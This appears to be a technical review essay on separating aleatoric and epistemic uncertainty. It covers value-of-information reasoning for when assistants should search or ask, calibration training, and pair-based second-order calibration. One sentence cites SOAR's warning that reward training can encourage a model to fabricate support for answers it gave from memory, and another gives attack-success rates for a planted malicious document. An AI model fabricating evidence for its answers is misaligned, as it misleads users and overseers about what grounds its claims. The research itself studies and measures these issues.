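Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, saw a different failure in a small test with noise they had added themselves. They trained networks on 1,000 points with inputs from 0 to 10, where the noise grew with the input, and then tested them on inputs from 10 to 15. Two of their four methods estimated constant noise in the new range, although the true noise kept growing. One of those two, Flipout, also gave zero epistemic uncertainty on the photographs of faces they examined in a second test, which they considered an anomaly.

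All this is strong evidence against trusting the estimates without checking them, but weaker evidence against the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. Two different quantities can rise together on a particular set of images, and a bad estimate of a quantity doesn't show that the quantity is meaningless. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori themselves recommend separating the two kinds, and found that ensembles, which combine several independently trained networks, separated them best overall.

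Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate the objection that better estimators would separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They reply that even in a simple linear model, as Gruber and colleagues showed, the formula for a prediction interval does not split into noise and ignorance parts that add up to the whole. But this result concerns intervals, and the entropies in the standard split do add up exactly. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the distinction is still useful for conveying a method's rough purpose and for choosing training data. They object mainly to applying it to conversations.

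They would rather start from the task. The companion piece reports that the estimator that best detected wrong answers was not the best at deciding which questions to leave unanswered, even though the two tasks sound nearly the same.

### Measuring uncertainty by the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* turns this advice into a general theory. Bickford Smith and colleagues begin with a decision and a loss, which is a payoff with the sign reversed. They define a system's uncertainty as the loss it expects from the best action available to it:

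uncertainty = min E(loss | a)

Familiar measures of uncertainty are then special cases. If the system must give a single number and its loss is the squared error, its uncertainty is the variance of its belief. If it must give a probability for every answer and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the truth, its uncertainty is the entropy of its belief. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore have different amounts of uncertainty if they have different decisions to make.

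The next step is to ask how much new data would reduce that uncertainty on average. The answer depends on the loss, how the system learns, and the policy for collecting data. Once these are fixed, the reducible part of the uncertainty is the average reduction from unlimited data, and the rest is irreducible. Bickford Smith and colleagues advise against putting much weight on this division, since nobody has unlimited data. They find it more useful to estimate the reduction from the next few observations. For a system that reasons by exact Bayesian updating, that estimate is the same as Raiffa and Schlaifer's value of a sample before subtracting its cost.

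On this account, the usual labels group together quantities that can differ. Bickford Smith and colleagues identify four that are called "aleatoric": the entropy of the system's prediction after unlimited data, the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, and the average entropy of the candidate models. The aleatoric term in the standard split is the last of these, but people often interpret it as one of the others.

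For the coin of unknown bias, the estimated epistemic uncertainty can differ widely from the uncertainty that tossing the coin would remove. The split puts the epistemic part at 0.28 bits. If the coin is fair, unlimited tosses will leave the entropy of the next toss at 1 bit, so the true reduction is 0. If the coin always lands heads, the reduction is the full 1 bit. The 0.28 bits is correct as an average over all the coins it might be, but it can be badly wrong for the actual coin.

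In tests that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, choosing training examples by mutual information produced better models than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to be the better estimate of how far the model's uncertainty would eventually fall. In their simple simulations, mutual information came closer to how much the model would learn about its parameters from the next observation, and they suggest that this explains its success. If so, mutual information has been useful because it roughly estimates the value of the next observation, not because it measures how much uncertainty can be reduced in the long run.

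### An uncertainty the usual data cannot touch

The objections so far concern loose wording and poor estimates. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the standard definition conflicts with the standard measure even when the system can calculate everything exactly.

The proof uses a world with two regions and a hidden switch that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the first region, every observation is a fair coin toss, independent of the switch. In the second, every observation equals the switch's setting. All the training data come from the first region, and the system has to predict an observation in the second.

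1. The system gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit.
2. Anyone who knew the setting of the switch would predict perfectly. The aleatoric term is therefore 0, and the epistemic term is the full 1 bit.
3. The training data contain no information about the switch. A million more observations from the first region would leave the epistemic term at exactly 1 bit.
4. A single observation from the second region reveals the setting and brings the term down to 0.

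By the standard measure, then, the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic. But more training data never reduces it, so it is not epistemic by the standard definition, which Young takes from Kendall and Gal, among others. If there are only two kinds of uncertainty, it must be aleatoric, but the measure's aleatoric term is 0. No way of classifying uncertainty can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

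Young concludes that being reducible is a property of an uncertainty together with a way of getting information, and divides uncertainty into three:

- **Aleatoric** uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden factor.
- **Sample-reducible** epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data of the usual kind.
- **Mechanism-reducible** epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from somewhere else.

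If a system reports only a single epistemic figure, its developers can't tell whether to collect more data or different data. Assistants routinely face the third category. For example, the kind of text used to train a model doesn't include whether a particular customer has a seat on tomorrow's flight. More such text would not help, but one call to the airline's database would.

The result still holds when readings are imperfect. If observations in the second region match the switch only 90% of the time, the epistemic term starts at 0.53 bits. Data from the first region don't change it, while ten observations from the second bring it below 0.01 bits on average. The result also holds if a tiny fraction of the usual data comes from the second region. If one training example in a million came from there, more data would eventually reveal the switch's setting, but the system would need on the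 order of a million examples to make much progress.

Young accepts that most researchers, if asked, would say "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young argues that this reply gives up the definition as written, because one then has to specify which data. The proof largely does not apply to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's version, because their modeller can count any data that seem obtainable.

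Young's stronger point is about practice. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the same source. Some papers validate an estimate by showing that it falls as the training set grows, and at least one popular method has that fall built into its formula. These practices all assume the literal definition, whatever their designers would say about it. (Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble, a common practical estimate of the epistemic term, can be far from its true value.)

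### When an observation adds epistemic uncertainty

Young then works out exactly how much an observation changes the epistemic term. Let J be the hidden factor, Y the answer and Z the new observation, and take everything the system already knows as given. The chain rule of information theory allows two ways of writing what Y and Z together reveal about J:

I(J; Y) + I(J; Z | Y) = I(J; Z) + I(J; Y | Z)

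The epistemic term is I(J; Y) before the observation and I(J; Y | Z) after it. Rearranging gives the fall:

I(J; Y) − I(J; Y | Z) = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The first term on the right is how much the observation reveals about the hidden factor, and the second is how much it would reveal to someone who already knew the answer. If the second is larger than the first, the epistemic term goes up.

For example, suppose the answer is a single random bit, 0 or 1, encrypted with a key that is another random bit. The key is the hidden factor J. The coded message is 0 if the answer and key match and 1 if they differ. Before the assistant sees the coded message, learning the key would not help it guess the answer, so the epistemic term is 0 and the whole bit of uncertainty counts as aleatoric. After it reads the coded message, the answer is still a 50–50 guess, but learning the key would now settle it,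 so the epistemic term rises to 1 bit.

Ordinary data can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Young simulated two candidate models that made identical predictions within the training range but differed in how widely values swung outside it. At a point just beyond that range, the epistemic term rose from about 0.017 bits with 2 training points to 0.021 bits with 32. In another case, where the data could eventually show which model was right, the term rose until about 12 points and then fell.

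The data Young describes as harmful worsens only the epistemic term. Total entropy cannot rise on average when a system sees more data and updates correctly, so any average rise in the epistemic part comes with at least as large a fall in the aleatoric part. In the encryption example, the total stays at 1 bit throughout. Reading the coded message leaves the assistant no worse off and makes the key worth getting.

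The example also shows a weakness in the simplest form of the value calculation, which considers one observation at a time. Neither the coded message nor the key has any value alone, even before subtracting its cost. An assistant using this calculation would therefore obtain neither, even if each cost only 0.1 and the pair would let it answer with certainty, for a net gain of 0.8. To avoid this mistake, it has to plan at least two steps ahead, and the number of combinations to consider grows quickly with each further step.

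### What the calculation takes for granted

To fill in the payoff table, the assistant had to know that records show when states signed treaties, that no web page reports a future coin toss, and that a fixture list cannot show which game a user has in mind. If it had known only that its best answer was 50% likely to be right, it could not have told the three rows apart. The four-step argument from the last section therefore also applies to the value of information.

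The value calculation requires a forecast of what each observation might show and how the answer would change. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that a system rarely knows the true process behind future data and must use its own model of that process instead. The resulting errors are likely to grow with the number of observations it tries to foresee. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback in their framework, since someone has to list the possible sources of uncertainty before measuring any of them. For example, a system must suspect that a question is ambiguous before it can consider asking the user.

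A supporter of the two-way split could argue that forecasting what a search would change is the same as diagnosing the uncertainty. This argument has merit. Under the log score described above, the epistemic term I(Y; θ) is exactly the value of observing the correct model θ, ignoring the effort of making the observation. Nobody can observe θ directly, but I(Y; θ) still limits the value of some observations that are possible. Evidence that bears on the answer only by helping to identify the correct model cannot reduce the entropy of the answer by more than I(Y; θ) on average. For the coin of unknown bias, this limit is 0.28 bits, and seeing one earlier toss reduces the entropy by an average of 0.08 bits. A system with a reliable estimate of the epistemic term could use it to rule out many pointless searches.

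The limit does not hold for evidence that bears directly on the answer. The epistemic term for "the game" is 0, but the user's reply removes a full bit of uncertainty because it concerns this particular question, not how the world works in general. So the split is useful for screening observations about how the world works, but it can be seriously misleading about observations that bear directly on the answer.

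Despite their doubts about the boundary, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give a further reason to track shared ignorance, which is that it can make separate events depend on one another. Say a user asks ten questions about a contract that the assistant hasn't read, and it is 50% sure of each answer. Suppose settling an answer gains the assistant 1 point, and reading the contract takes 3 points off its score. Reading it for a single question would then yield 1 − 3 = −2, but reading it for all ten would yield 10 − 3 = 7. An assistant that treated the ten uncertainties as separate coin tosses would never open the contract. The value calculation is correct only if the system's beliefs reflect that one document would settle all ten questions.

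The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to, and much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as telling the kinds of uncertainty apart. If any ability to predict what a search, a question or more thought would change is enough, then the value-based view requires it too. If it means calculating one epistemic amount and one aleatoric amount, those two figures are not enough to decide between investigating and answering, as in the examples of the game and the archive.

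An assistant may also be able to estimate the value of looking without explicitly identifying where its uncertainty comes from. It could record how much its answers improved after searching and after asking, and learn to predict the improvement from the wording of the question. With enough examples, it would learn that searching helps with questions about treaties but not coin tosses, though it might have no concept of chance. This would come close to the counterexample that the original claim rules out. But the record would help little with a new kind of question, where the assistant would have to work out what it was missing and where to find it.

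## The case that one confidence figure is enough

A system that learns from experience when it helps to search might need very little information about itself. In the simplest version, it uses one number, the estimated chance that its current best answer is right, and investigates whenever that number falls below a threshold.

The payoffs determine the threshold. Suppose again that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a lookup that always settles the question deducts 0.1. With a chance p of being right, answering straight away earns

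p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, and looking up earns 0.9. The lookup is better whenever 2p − 1 is less than 0.9, which means whenever p is below 95%. If a wrong answer loses L points and a lookup deducts c, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(1 + L). It rises to about 99% when a wrong answer loses 10 points, and falls to 70% when the lookup deducts 0.6 and a wrong answer loses 1.

This rule does not include the source of the uncertainty, but it assumes that p is accurate and that a lookup would settle the question.

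### Where the figure comes from

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes little computation, but it measures confidence in only one wording. If a model could state the same fact in ten ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when their combined probability is high.

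Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning before calculating the entropy. If five answers are "Paris" and five are "The capital is Paris", the entropy over wordings is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss, but the entropy over meanings is 0. Generating all those answers takes time, and disagreement among them doesn't show whether the model lacks a fact or the question has two readings.

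One can also ask the model how sure it is. In 2022, Kadavath and co-authors found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could estimate the chance that their own answers were right. Later results were less encouraging. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant makes it overconfident. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), Jenane, Walha and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model for its confidence on factual questions and found a calibration error of 42 percentage points. The model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5.

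Training can correct much of this. Jenane and colleagues measured how much the model's repeated answers varied, converted that spread into a probability of error, and rewarded the model for giving a figure close to that probability. The calibration error fell to 7 points and the AUROC rose to 0.82. On school mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, the calibration error was 3 points. The trained model gives its figure without generating repeated answers.

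Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used right and wrong answers instead. Their reward for stating a confidence p is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

which is highest when p = q. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.36 if it says 60% and only 0.20 if it says 100%, so it gains nothing by bluffing. Training with this reward cut the calibration error from 38 points to 5 and left accuracy slightly higher than before.

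### The discrimination gap

Yona and colleagues conjecture that language models may never completely separate their right answers from their wrong ones, and call this shortfall the discrimination gap. In the studies they reviewed, the AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task.

Researchers simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%. The loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above, and they know of no method that reaches that level on questions requiring a lot of factual knowledge.

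The gap matters much less for a system that can look things up. On 100 questions, the simulated model starts with 75 right answers, and withholding 52% of them loses 39 points. If it looked up those 39 instead, at 0.1 points each, it would keep them all and lose only 3.9 points. So a confidence figure that is too imprecise for deciding when to stay silent can still be good enough for deciding when to search. The remaining errors are the confident ones, which the system never looks up under this rule.

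Yona and colleagues propose faithful uncertainty as a target they consider more achievable than eliminating errors. A model is faithful when the confidence it expresses in words matches its intrinsic confidence, meaning how likely it would be to give the same answer if asked again. A model that says "probably 1683, but I'm not sure", and would say 1684 on many other tries, is faithful whichever year is correct. The researchers would keep the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states without qualification. They are optimistic because faithfulness depends only on the model's internal state, whereas eliminating errors requires the model's answers to match the outside world.

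Yona and colleagues argue that a model needs a usable sense of its own uncertainty more when it has a search engine. Tools solve what they call the storage problem, since the model no longer has to contain every fact, but create a control problem. The system has to decide when to search, when to stop, and whether to believe a web page that contradicts the model's prior belief. If the model has no usable sense of its own uncertainty, the surrounding software must make these decisions on some other basis, such as the type of question. They therefore describe faithful uncertainty as the control layer for tool use.

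Current models fall well short of expressing their intrinsic uncertainty faithfully. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes earlier experiments by Yona and co-authors in which leading models largely failed to do so, even with special prompts. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), by Liu, Caciularu, Yona and colleagues, presents a possible remedy. The model attaches a confidence figure to each sentence and earns a reward when that figure is close to how consistently it makes the same claim across repeated answers. Among the more faithful responses, training gives extra weight to those whose faithfulness the model also predicted correctly. Liu and colleagues report results up to 63% better than with standard reinforcement learning.

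However, the lookup rule depends on ordinary calibration, which Liu and colleagues call factual calibration to distinguish it from faithful calibration. Suppose a model is asked when several states signed a treaty and answers "1683" ten times out of ten, but the correct year is 1684. Its faithful confidence is close to 100%, so it does not search, and it loses a point. Faithful uncertainty can therefore guide searching only to the extent that a model's consistent answers tend to be true.

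Yona and colleagues also write that a single score is not enough to communicate uncertainty well, because "it depends on what you meant" and "I do not recall" are different messages. They list tracing the source of the uncertainty as an open problem.

### Acting on the figure

Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compute a confidence figure before the model generates any text. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately, then take a weighted average of the probability of "Yes" across its internal layers and several positions in the text. On mathematics problems with a 14-billion-parameter model, this took 0.3 seconds per question and reached an AUROC of 0.67. Semantic entropy took 152 seconds and reached 0.60, while the probability of the written answer took 25 seconds and reached 0.69. On trivia questions, the quick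 method reached 0.72 and the best of the slower ones 0.78.

They then used the figure to decide when a small model should retrieve documents, and also when it should pass a question to a larger model. At some thresholds the system saved resources with no loss of accuracy, even though the figure was often badly calibrated, with an error of 26.5 points for the 14-billion-parameter model on trivia. Someone who picks a threshold by trying several on sample questions needs only a figure that ranks the questions well. Calibration matters when the threshold is calculated, like the 95% above.

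Guo and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence and used that figure to decide when to retrieve documents. On 2,500 factual questions, their system answered 41.6% of them correctly and retrieved documents for 48.1%. Accuracy was 25.9% with no retrieval and 28.4% with retrieval on every question. An untrained model that stated its confidence scored 21.8%, so asking for a figure did not by itself improve accuracy.

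But some of the gain almost certainly came from training that improved the answers themselves, not just from better decisions about when to retrieve. On Natural Questions, never retrieving scored 29.2%, always retrieving scored 25.4%, and the trained system scored 52.4%. Choosing the better of the first two for every question would score at most 54.6%, and only if they never both got the same question right.

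### Training the habit

Other developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search, with or without a stated confidence. The obvious reward, given for each right answer, teaches the model to search constantly. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way in *SAAS*, and by step 50 it searched on nearly every question. By the end, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

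A flat penalty for each search also failed. The agent began to skip searches it needed, and training collapsed at around step 250. The share of questions the agent could answer from memory rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so any fixed list of questions that need a search would have gone out of date.

Tang and colleagues instead have the agent attempt each training question several times with search and several times without. If enough of the attempts without search succeed, they penalize every search on that question. If only attempts with search succeed, they penalize only searches beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt. They apply penalties only to right answers, and only after the agent has learned to search well. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method gave 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. The most accurate competing method reached 49.8%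 but used 2.19 searches per question.

*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) also compares attempts with and without tools. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes earlier designs, including IKEA, which rewards right answers that needed fewer searches; R1-Searcher++, which trains the model to memorise what it finds; and Frugal-RAG, which teaches an explicit decision to stop.

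In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to the one-figure view. They first train a model to answer both from memory and with search. They then sample several answers from memory to each training question, label the question "yes" if at least half are right, and train the model to predict that label after reasoning about its own knowledge. In use, the model answers from memory if it predicts "yes" and searches if it predicts "no". The results below are averages over seven benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter model.

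| Training | Right answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 23.1% | 0 |
| Reward for right answers only | 38.1% | 1.64 |
| Same, with a flat penalty per search | 33.2% | 0.77 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 |

AdaSearch made a third fewer searches than the agent that searched on almost everything, and was about two percentage points less accurate. When it chose to rely on memory, its memory was good enough only 45% of the time. At the paper's assumed price of half a cent per search, AdaSearch saves about 0.28 cents per question, so the agent that nearly always searches is better value if a right answer is worth more than roughly 13 cents. But AdaSearch was also about 20% faster, and in a test with a malicious document planted in the search results, the attack succeeded 77% of the time instead of 92%.

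*SOAR* (2026) objects that this kind of training rewards an agent for answering correctly from memory even if it ignored the evidence it retrieved, which can encourage it to fabricate support.

Commercial products have also acquired search habits. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five of them on 200 common-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news stories from November 2025, which the researchers believed were too recent for the models' training data. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of those correctly. On 90 others, it said it lacked the information but did not search. It seems to have had a usable signal that it lacked knowledge, without being in the habit of acting on it.

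The two better products, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, were selective about searching partly because of how the questions were worded. More than half of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", and almost none of the common-knowledge questions did. The two products scored about 0.84 on news questions with such a clue and about 0.57 on those without, on a scale from −1 to 1 for searching and then answering correctly. The products also received somewhat different instructions, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan call the study preliminary.

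### What a diagnosis is worth

The threshold rule goes wrong when a lookup cannot settle the question. Suppose half of the questions on which an assistant is 50% sure are like the treaty question and half are like the coin question. As in the last section, a lookup that deducts 0.1 points gains a net 0.9 on a treaty question and loses 0.1 on a coin question, so always looking up averages 0.40. An assistant that could tell the two kinds apart would look up only the treaty questions and average 0.45. If a lookup deducted 0.6 points, always looking up would average −0.10, so an assistant that couldn't tell them apart should never look anything up and would average 0, while an assistant that could would average 0.20.

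| Points deducted per lookup | Best average without a diagnosis | Average with a perfect diagnosis | Gain | Accuracy a diagnosis must exceed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 90% |

In general, if a share s of the questions is like the coin and a lookup deducts c, a perfect diagnosis gains the smaller of s × c and (1 − s)(1 − c). Diagnosis matters most when the deduction is large but investigating the right questions is still worthwhile. If the deduction is tiny, wasted lookups lose little, and if it is nearly as large as the value of the answer, even a well-chosen lookup gains little.

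The last column assumes that the diagnosis is equally accurate on both kinds of question. With a cheap lookup, an assistant that diagnosed correctly 85% of the time would do worse than one that looked everything up, because it would fail to look up too many treaties. A web search at half a cent is usually cheap enough for this to be true, but a day of an agent's work or a laboratory test may not be.

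The gain also depends on how many questions are like the coin, and the benchmarks in these experiments contain very few. Chen and colleagues chose questions with clear-cut answers and treated any remaining aleatoric uncertainty as negligible, so one figure was bound to look nearly sufficient. The method of Tang and colleagues has a related limitation, because it does not penalize searching on questions that the agent cannot answer with or without search. AdaSearch's developers did test their model on questions that nobody can answer. The model chose to search on all of them, and the developers counted every search as correct.

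Futile searching can add expense and also make models more likely to answer when they should not. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because the answer was unknown, the premise was false or essential information was missing. Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, it lowered the rate at which models correctly withheld a definite answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, without which the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search also doubled the cost per correct response, counting text and searches together.

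A single figure also cannot show whether to search or to ask the user. An assistant with only that figure could try the step with the smaller deduction first, then the other if it is still unsure. Suppose half of the cases where its confidence is 50% are like the treaty and half are like "the game", and that a lookup deducts 0.1 and a question to the user deducts 0.2. Searching first and then asking if needed scores 0.9 on the treaties and 0.7 on the games, an average of 0.80. An assistant that could tell the two kinds apart would average 0.85. If a lookup deducted 0.6 instead, the assistant should ask first, and would average 0.50, compared with 0.60 for one that could tell them apart.

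## What calibration a diagnosis would need

Those gains depend on a correct diagnosis, and ordinary calibration does not show whether a diagnosis is correct. An assistant that is perfectly calibrated when it gives 50% on both coin flips and treaty dates would remain so even if it labelled each uncertainty "chance" or "ignorance" at random. Checking the labels requires knowing how far the assistant's 50% is from the true probability, which is ½ for heads but either 0 or 1 for a treaty having been signed in a given year. Two answers to the same question can reveal that distance, but one cannot.

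### Predicting two answers at once

Imagine that the assistant has to predict two independent true answers to the same question. For the coin, these are two separate tosses. For the treaty, they are the dates in two accurate reference books. The assistant should predict:

| Pair of answers | Coin (heads or tails) | Treaty (1683 or 1684) |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads, or both 1683 | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
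| Both tails, or both 1684 | 25% | 50% |

Each answer taken alone still has a probability of 50%, but the tosses should match half the time and the dates every time. Seeing one toss should therefore leave the assistant's probability for the other at 50%, while seeing one date should make it certain of the other.

A joint prediction is a prediction about several answers together. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a drawing that a random person might call a rabbit or a duck. A network that gives each label 50% may have learned that people are split, or that they all agree but not yet on which label. Its joint prediction for two people's labels would distinguish these cases, because only in the second would it predict that the labels always match.

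Osband and colleagues prove that a system can score well on single answers and still make decisions no better than random guesses. But a good score on joint predictions guarantees nearly optimal decisions. For example, a bet that two answers will match is a sure win for the treaty and an even gamble for the coin, although the prediction for a single answer is 50% in both cases.

"Epistemic Neural Networks" introduces the epinet, a small network attached to an ordinary one. It takes a random number as an extra input, and developers run it with many different numbers. If the prediction stays at 50% throughout, the system is treating the uncertainty as chance, whereas swings between "certainly a rabbit" and "certainly a duck" mean it is treating the uncertainty as ignorance. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an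 ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of them. This makes joint predictions practical without a large ensemble, but it does not ensure that the system's split between chance and ignorance is right.

### Training on pairs

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gets the split from the training data. Each training example is a question with two independent answers. The network learns, with the standard loss function, to predict the first answer from the question alone and the second from the question and the first answer.

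The title refers to copying from a neighbour in an exam, which doesn't help a student who already knows the material. Similarly, seeing one toss of a coin doesn't improve the predictions of a network that has already learned the coin's true odds. If a network's prediction changes after it sees an answer, the change is a sign of something it had not learned.

Write P(y) for the probability the network gives to an answer y, and P(y | y) for the probability it gives to y again after seeing y once. The measure of cheating is

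V = P(y) × [P(y | y) − P(y)]

V is ½ × (½ − ½) = 0 for the fair coin and ½ × (1 − ½) = ¼ for the treaty. For the coin of completely unknown bias, one head raises the chance of another to ⅔, so V is ½ × (⅔ − ½), or about 0.083.

The true probability of y, p, may vary among questions that the network cannot distinguish. Two independent answers to the same question are both y with probability p², so the share of pairs in which both answers are y gives the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average of p leaves the variance of p. If the network is calibrated on pairs, V equals this variance, which is the average squared distance between the network's probability and the true one. On the treaty question, the network gives y a probability of ½, but the true probability is 0 or 1, so the distance is always ½ and V is ¼.

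With only one answer per question, it is in general impossible to tell how far a network's probabilities are from the true ones without making assumptions about the process behind them. Johnson and colleagues prove that second-order calibration, which requires estimates of this distance to be right on average, is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers to the same question. Developers can therefore pursue it with the techniques they already use for single answers.

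The theory also gives guarantees for a network calibrated on pairs. Suppose the network gives many coins a 50% chance of heads with a V of at most 0.0005. Then at least 95% of those coins have a true chance of heads within 10 percentage points of 50%.

Another guarantee is an upper limit on how often the network gives a false answer, meaning one that the true process would never produce. The limit is one minus the ratio P(y) / P(y | y). For the coin, the ratio is 1 and the limit is 0, since "heads" is always a possible result. For the treaty, the ratio is ½ and the limit is 50%.

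### Three tests of pair training

Johnson and colleagues first used small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The network had to predict what share of people would choose each label and estimate its own squared error. In a harder version, they scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra classes. The table gives errors summed over the classes.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
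|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair training, better of two versions | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's real error nearly tripled on the harder pictures, but its estimate of that error did not change. The epinet that Johnson and colleagues trained on the same labels one at a time also underestimated its error. With pair training, the estimate was within about 4% of the real error on both the original and harder pictures, and the pair-trained network classified the original pictures as accurately as the ensemble did.

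The second test trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a random true statement, for example that the digit is even or how it is spelled. Early digits came up often in training and later ones rarely. The model therefore had to handle varied wording and missing knowledge at the same time, as a real assistant does.

For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the statement that the digit is spelled "seven" got a confidence of 0.09 and the statement that it is even got 0.53, close to the rates of about 10% and 50% at which a guesser would be right. The statement that the digit is six got 0.29, which looks too high unless the model had partial knowledge. Over 3,000 digits, the rate of false statements was usually a little below the theoretical limit. Filtering by this confidence removed false statements at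 least as well as filtering by the probability of the text or by agreement among repeated answers. The method failed on some malformed sentences, giving ratios of 10,000 or more when the theoretical maximum is 1.

In the last test, a model learned to cross a simulated frozen lake by imitating experts. One patch of ice was unsafe, and its position changed from run to run. The experts always knew where it was, but the model could see it only half the time. An ordinary imitator would sometimes walk across the hidden patch, because experts do cross the lake. The pair-trained model crossed when it could see the patch and went around the lake when it could not. So it behaved differently depending on whether the experts' routes varied because of preference or because of something it could not see. The model could not search for the patch, so the test does not show whether it would investigate at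 the right times.

### What more answers buy

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from two answers to any number, k. Its example is a model that reads X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. Every scan with that prediction could be ambiguous, or half could clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the data are half yes and half no in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

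Ahdritz and colleagues study a system that predicts a mixture, which is a set of possible probabilities with a weight for each. The system is higher-order calibrated if, across all the cases that get the same mixture, the true probabilities are distributed according to its weights. They prove that the aleatoric part of the entropy split then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over those cases. The epistemic part equals the average divergence of the true probabilities from the system's overall prediction. The proof requires no assumptions about how the data arise, whereas the usual Bayesian guarantees require the true model to be among those the system considers.

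Two answers fix the average and the variance of the true probabilities but not their full distribution. Consider two groups of scans:

- In group A, half the scans have a 25% chance that a doctor recommends a cast, and half have a 75% chance.
- In group B, an eighth of the scans have no chance, an eighth are certain, and the rest have a 50% chance.

In both groups, two doctors both recommend a cast for 31.3% of the scans, and three doctors all do so for 21.9%. The groups first differ with four doctors, who all recommend a cast for 16.0% of the scans in A and 17.2% in B. The aleatoric entropy is 0.81 bits in A and 0.75 bits in B, so an estimate based only on pairs of doctors cannot be exactly right for both groups.

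The example also suggests that pairs of answers provide most of what a diagnosis needs. Ahdritz and colleagues show that two answers are enough if one measures uncertainty by squared error instead of entropy. For the full mixture, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of answers per question, so halving the error takes four times as many answers. One of their procedures, which corrects a model after training, also needs a number of examples that grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power k. With ten possible answers, going from pairs to sets of four multiplies that factor by 100.

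### Where the second answer comes from

Repeated answers are easy to get in some settings. Several experts can label the same image, and a developer training a small model to imitate a large one can query the large one repeatedly. But a patient's illness has only one outcome to observe. Ahdritz and colleagues argue that the need for repeated answers is inherent to the task, because one answer per case looks the same whether the cases in a group are ambiguous or the model just can't tell them apart.

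The two answers in each training pair must also be independent. Two news reports of the same coin toss always agree, so a network trained on such pairs would learn to treat the outcomes of coin tosses as facts it had failed to memorise. Two websites that copied the same wrong date would also agree.

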